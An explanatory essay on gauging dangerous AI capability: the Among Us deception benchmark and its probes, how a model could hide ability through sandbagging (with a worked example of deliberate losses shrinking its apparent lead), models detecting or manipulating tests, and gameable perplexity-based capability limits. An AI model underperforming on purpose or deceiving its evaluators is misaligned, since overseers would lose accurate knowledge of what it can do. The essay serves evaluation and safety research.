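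In the video game Among Us, a few impostors hide among the crew of a spaceship. The crew win by finishing their chores or voting out all the impostors. The impostors kill crew members in secret, and win once the crew no longer outnumber them. The paper *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) presents a text version of the game for language models. Earlier tests of deception typically checked whether a model made a false statement on some topic or chose the deceptive one of two options. In this game, impostors lie because it helps them win, without being told what to lie about.

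Golechha and Garriga-Alonso rated 18 models separately for deceiving others as an impostor and for detecting deception as a crew member. They call the first rating Deception Elo and point out that, unlike a percentage score, it has no upper limit. Models trained with reinforcement learning were comparatively much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. If that holds outside the game, using one such model to monitor another may be less safe than it sounds.

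The finding needs careful reading, because the two ratings have no common zero. A simple model of the game would be

log-odds of impostors winning = (deception rating − detection rating − advantage of the crew) × constant

Adding 300 points to every deception and detection rating changes no prediction. Neither does adding 300 to the deception ratings alone, if the crew's advantage also rises by 300. A model's deception rating therefore can't be meaningfully compared with its own detection rating, though it can be meaningful that one model leads another by 200 points in deception and only 50 in detection.

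Crew members outnumber impostors, which can distort even that comparison. In a mixed team, one perceptive crew member has less influence on the result than one skilful impostor, so detection ratings would be closer together than deception ratings even if the models differed equally in both skills. Impostors can also win by killing efficiently and saying little, so a high deception rating may partly reflect good planning rather than skill at deceiving.

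The study included a measurement that doesn't depend on who wins. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activations, using examples in which a model was instructed to pretend to be dishonest. The probes recognised deceptive statements in the game with an AUROC above 95%, which means that more than 95% of the time, a random deceptive statement scored higher than a random honest one. The researchers also found two internal features that detected deception well, but couldn't use them to make the model lie less.

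A model's deception rating in Among Us is at best suggestive evidence that it has crossed a safety threshold. The rating shows which models deceive better than others of the same period in a game where the rules call for deception. Nobody has measured how a 200-point lead relates to success at hiding sabotage from a company's engineers, and no reference agent is known to be capable of that.

### What can hide a crossing

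Some games stop measuring ability before the agents stop improving. Two agents that never lose at tic-tac-toe draw every game and get the same rating, even if their other abilities differ. Rating gaps shrink gradually as draws become more common. An agent that wins 10% of its games against a rival and draws the rest leads by 35 points. If both improve until it wins 1% and draws the rest, its lead shrinks to 3.5 points. Someone who expected dangerous ability to appear as a large lead would miss it in such a game.

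Weak prompting hides ability too. On Game Arena, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 101 points with a new harness. For early 2026, Apollo Research forecast scores of 54% on SWE-Bench Verified with basic tools and prompts (low elicitation) and 87% with tools and prompts that developers had optimised (high elicitation). The choice of tools and prompts would therefore decide whether the models had crossed a threshold of 70%.

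A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI says it is still developing tests for this, and Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Sandbagging distorts ratings easily. Suppose a model is 400 points stronger than its opponents and should win 91% of its games. If it deliberately loses 30% of the games it would have won, its win rate drops to 64% and its apparent lead to 97 points. In the invented example above, that drop would move a model from well over the threshold to below it.

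Ratings have some advantages when deliberate underperformance is a concern. A company that enters a public leaderboard wants its model to do well, whereas in a test for dangerous abilities a low score lets it release the model sooner. Games also leave a record of every move, so analysts can look for a model that solves hard positions but blunders in easy ones. A model that holds back only on dangerous tasks would succeed at them far less often than its rating predicts. That mismatch could have an innocent explanation, such as a lack of training in hacking, but it would be a good reason to look more closely.

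Ratings from play may also become more important as other tests run out. Companies partly justify releasing a model by pointing to tests it fails, which put an upper bound on the risk. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that few such tests are left, and suggests using problems nobody has solved yet. A pool of opponents does not run out in the same way, but it doesn't supply the missing upper bound, because a model that loses to a dangerous rival may still be dangerous itself.

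### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

In November 2026, the debate moved from thresholds for single dangers to limits on AI capability as a whole. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. People would therefore be the reference agents, and the reference could move as their abilities change.

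The proposed yardstick does not involve people, however. It is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist had recommended a week earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. The logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, is

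log-perplexity = average of −log(probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next)

With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. At these values, the typical probability given to the right token is 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

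OpenAI measured all its models on the same text from its own codebase, so every model's loss would fall if they all improved, whereas a relative rating would not show the improvement. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, a change of pace that no ranking of models against each other could have shown. At the newer rate, the loss would take about five months to fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's window, compared with nearly three years at the older rate.

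In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply of 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit based on loss alone would have treated the two models as equals. The scores seem to be on Epoch AI's scale, and if so, the gap between them equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace.

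Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and thinks the measure is easy to game. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but probably not every subtler one. A lab could therefore make its model underperform on purpose, without the model taking any part in it.

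Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as one part of a larger agreement, because it would slow progress and labs could correct the measure over time. Besides gaming of the measure, their main worry is that labs would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then advance very quickly once someone lifted or broke it. They also think that further training may already be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, and a limit on perplexity would not prevent that.

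Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they do not say where it should be or who would check that labs respect it. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and is not tied to tests that could guide action. Comparing perplexity between labs is probably the easier problem, since Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build a shared dataset fairly easily. Linking a given loss to people's ability to monitor a model would require models of known behaviour on both sides of the limit, as would linking a rating to a dangerous task.
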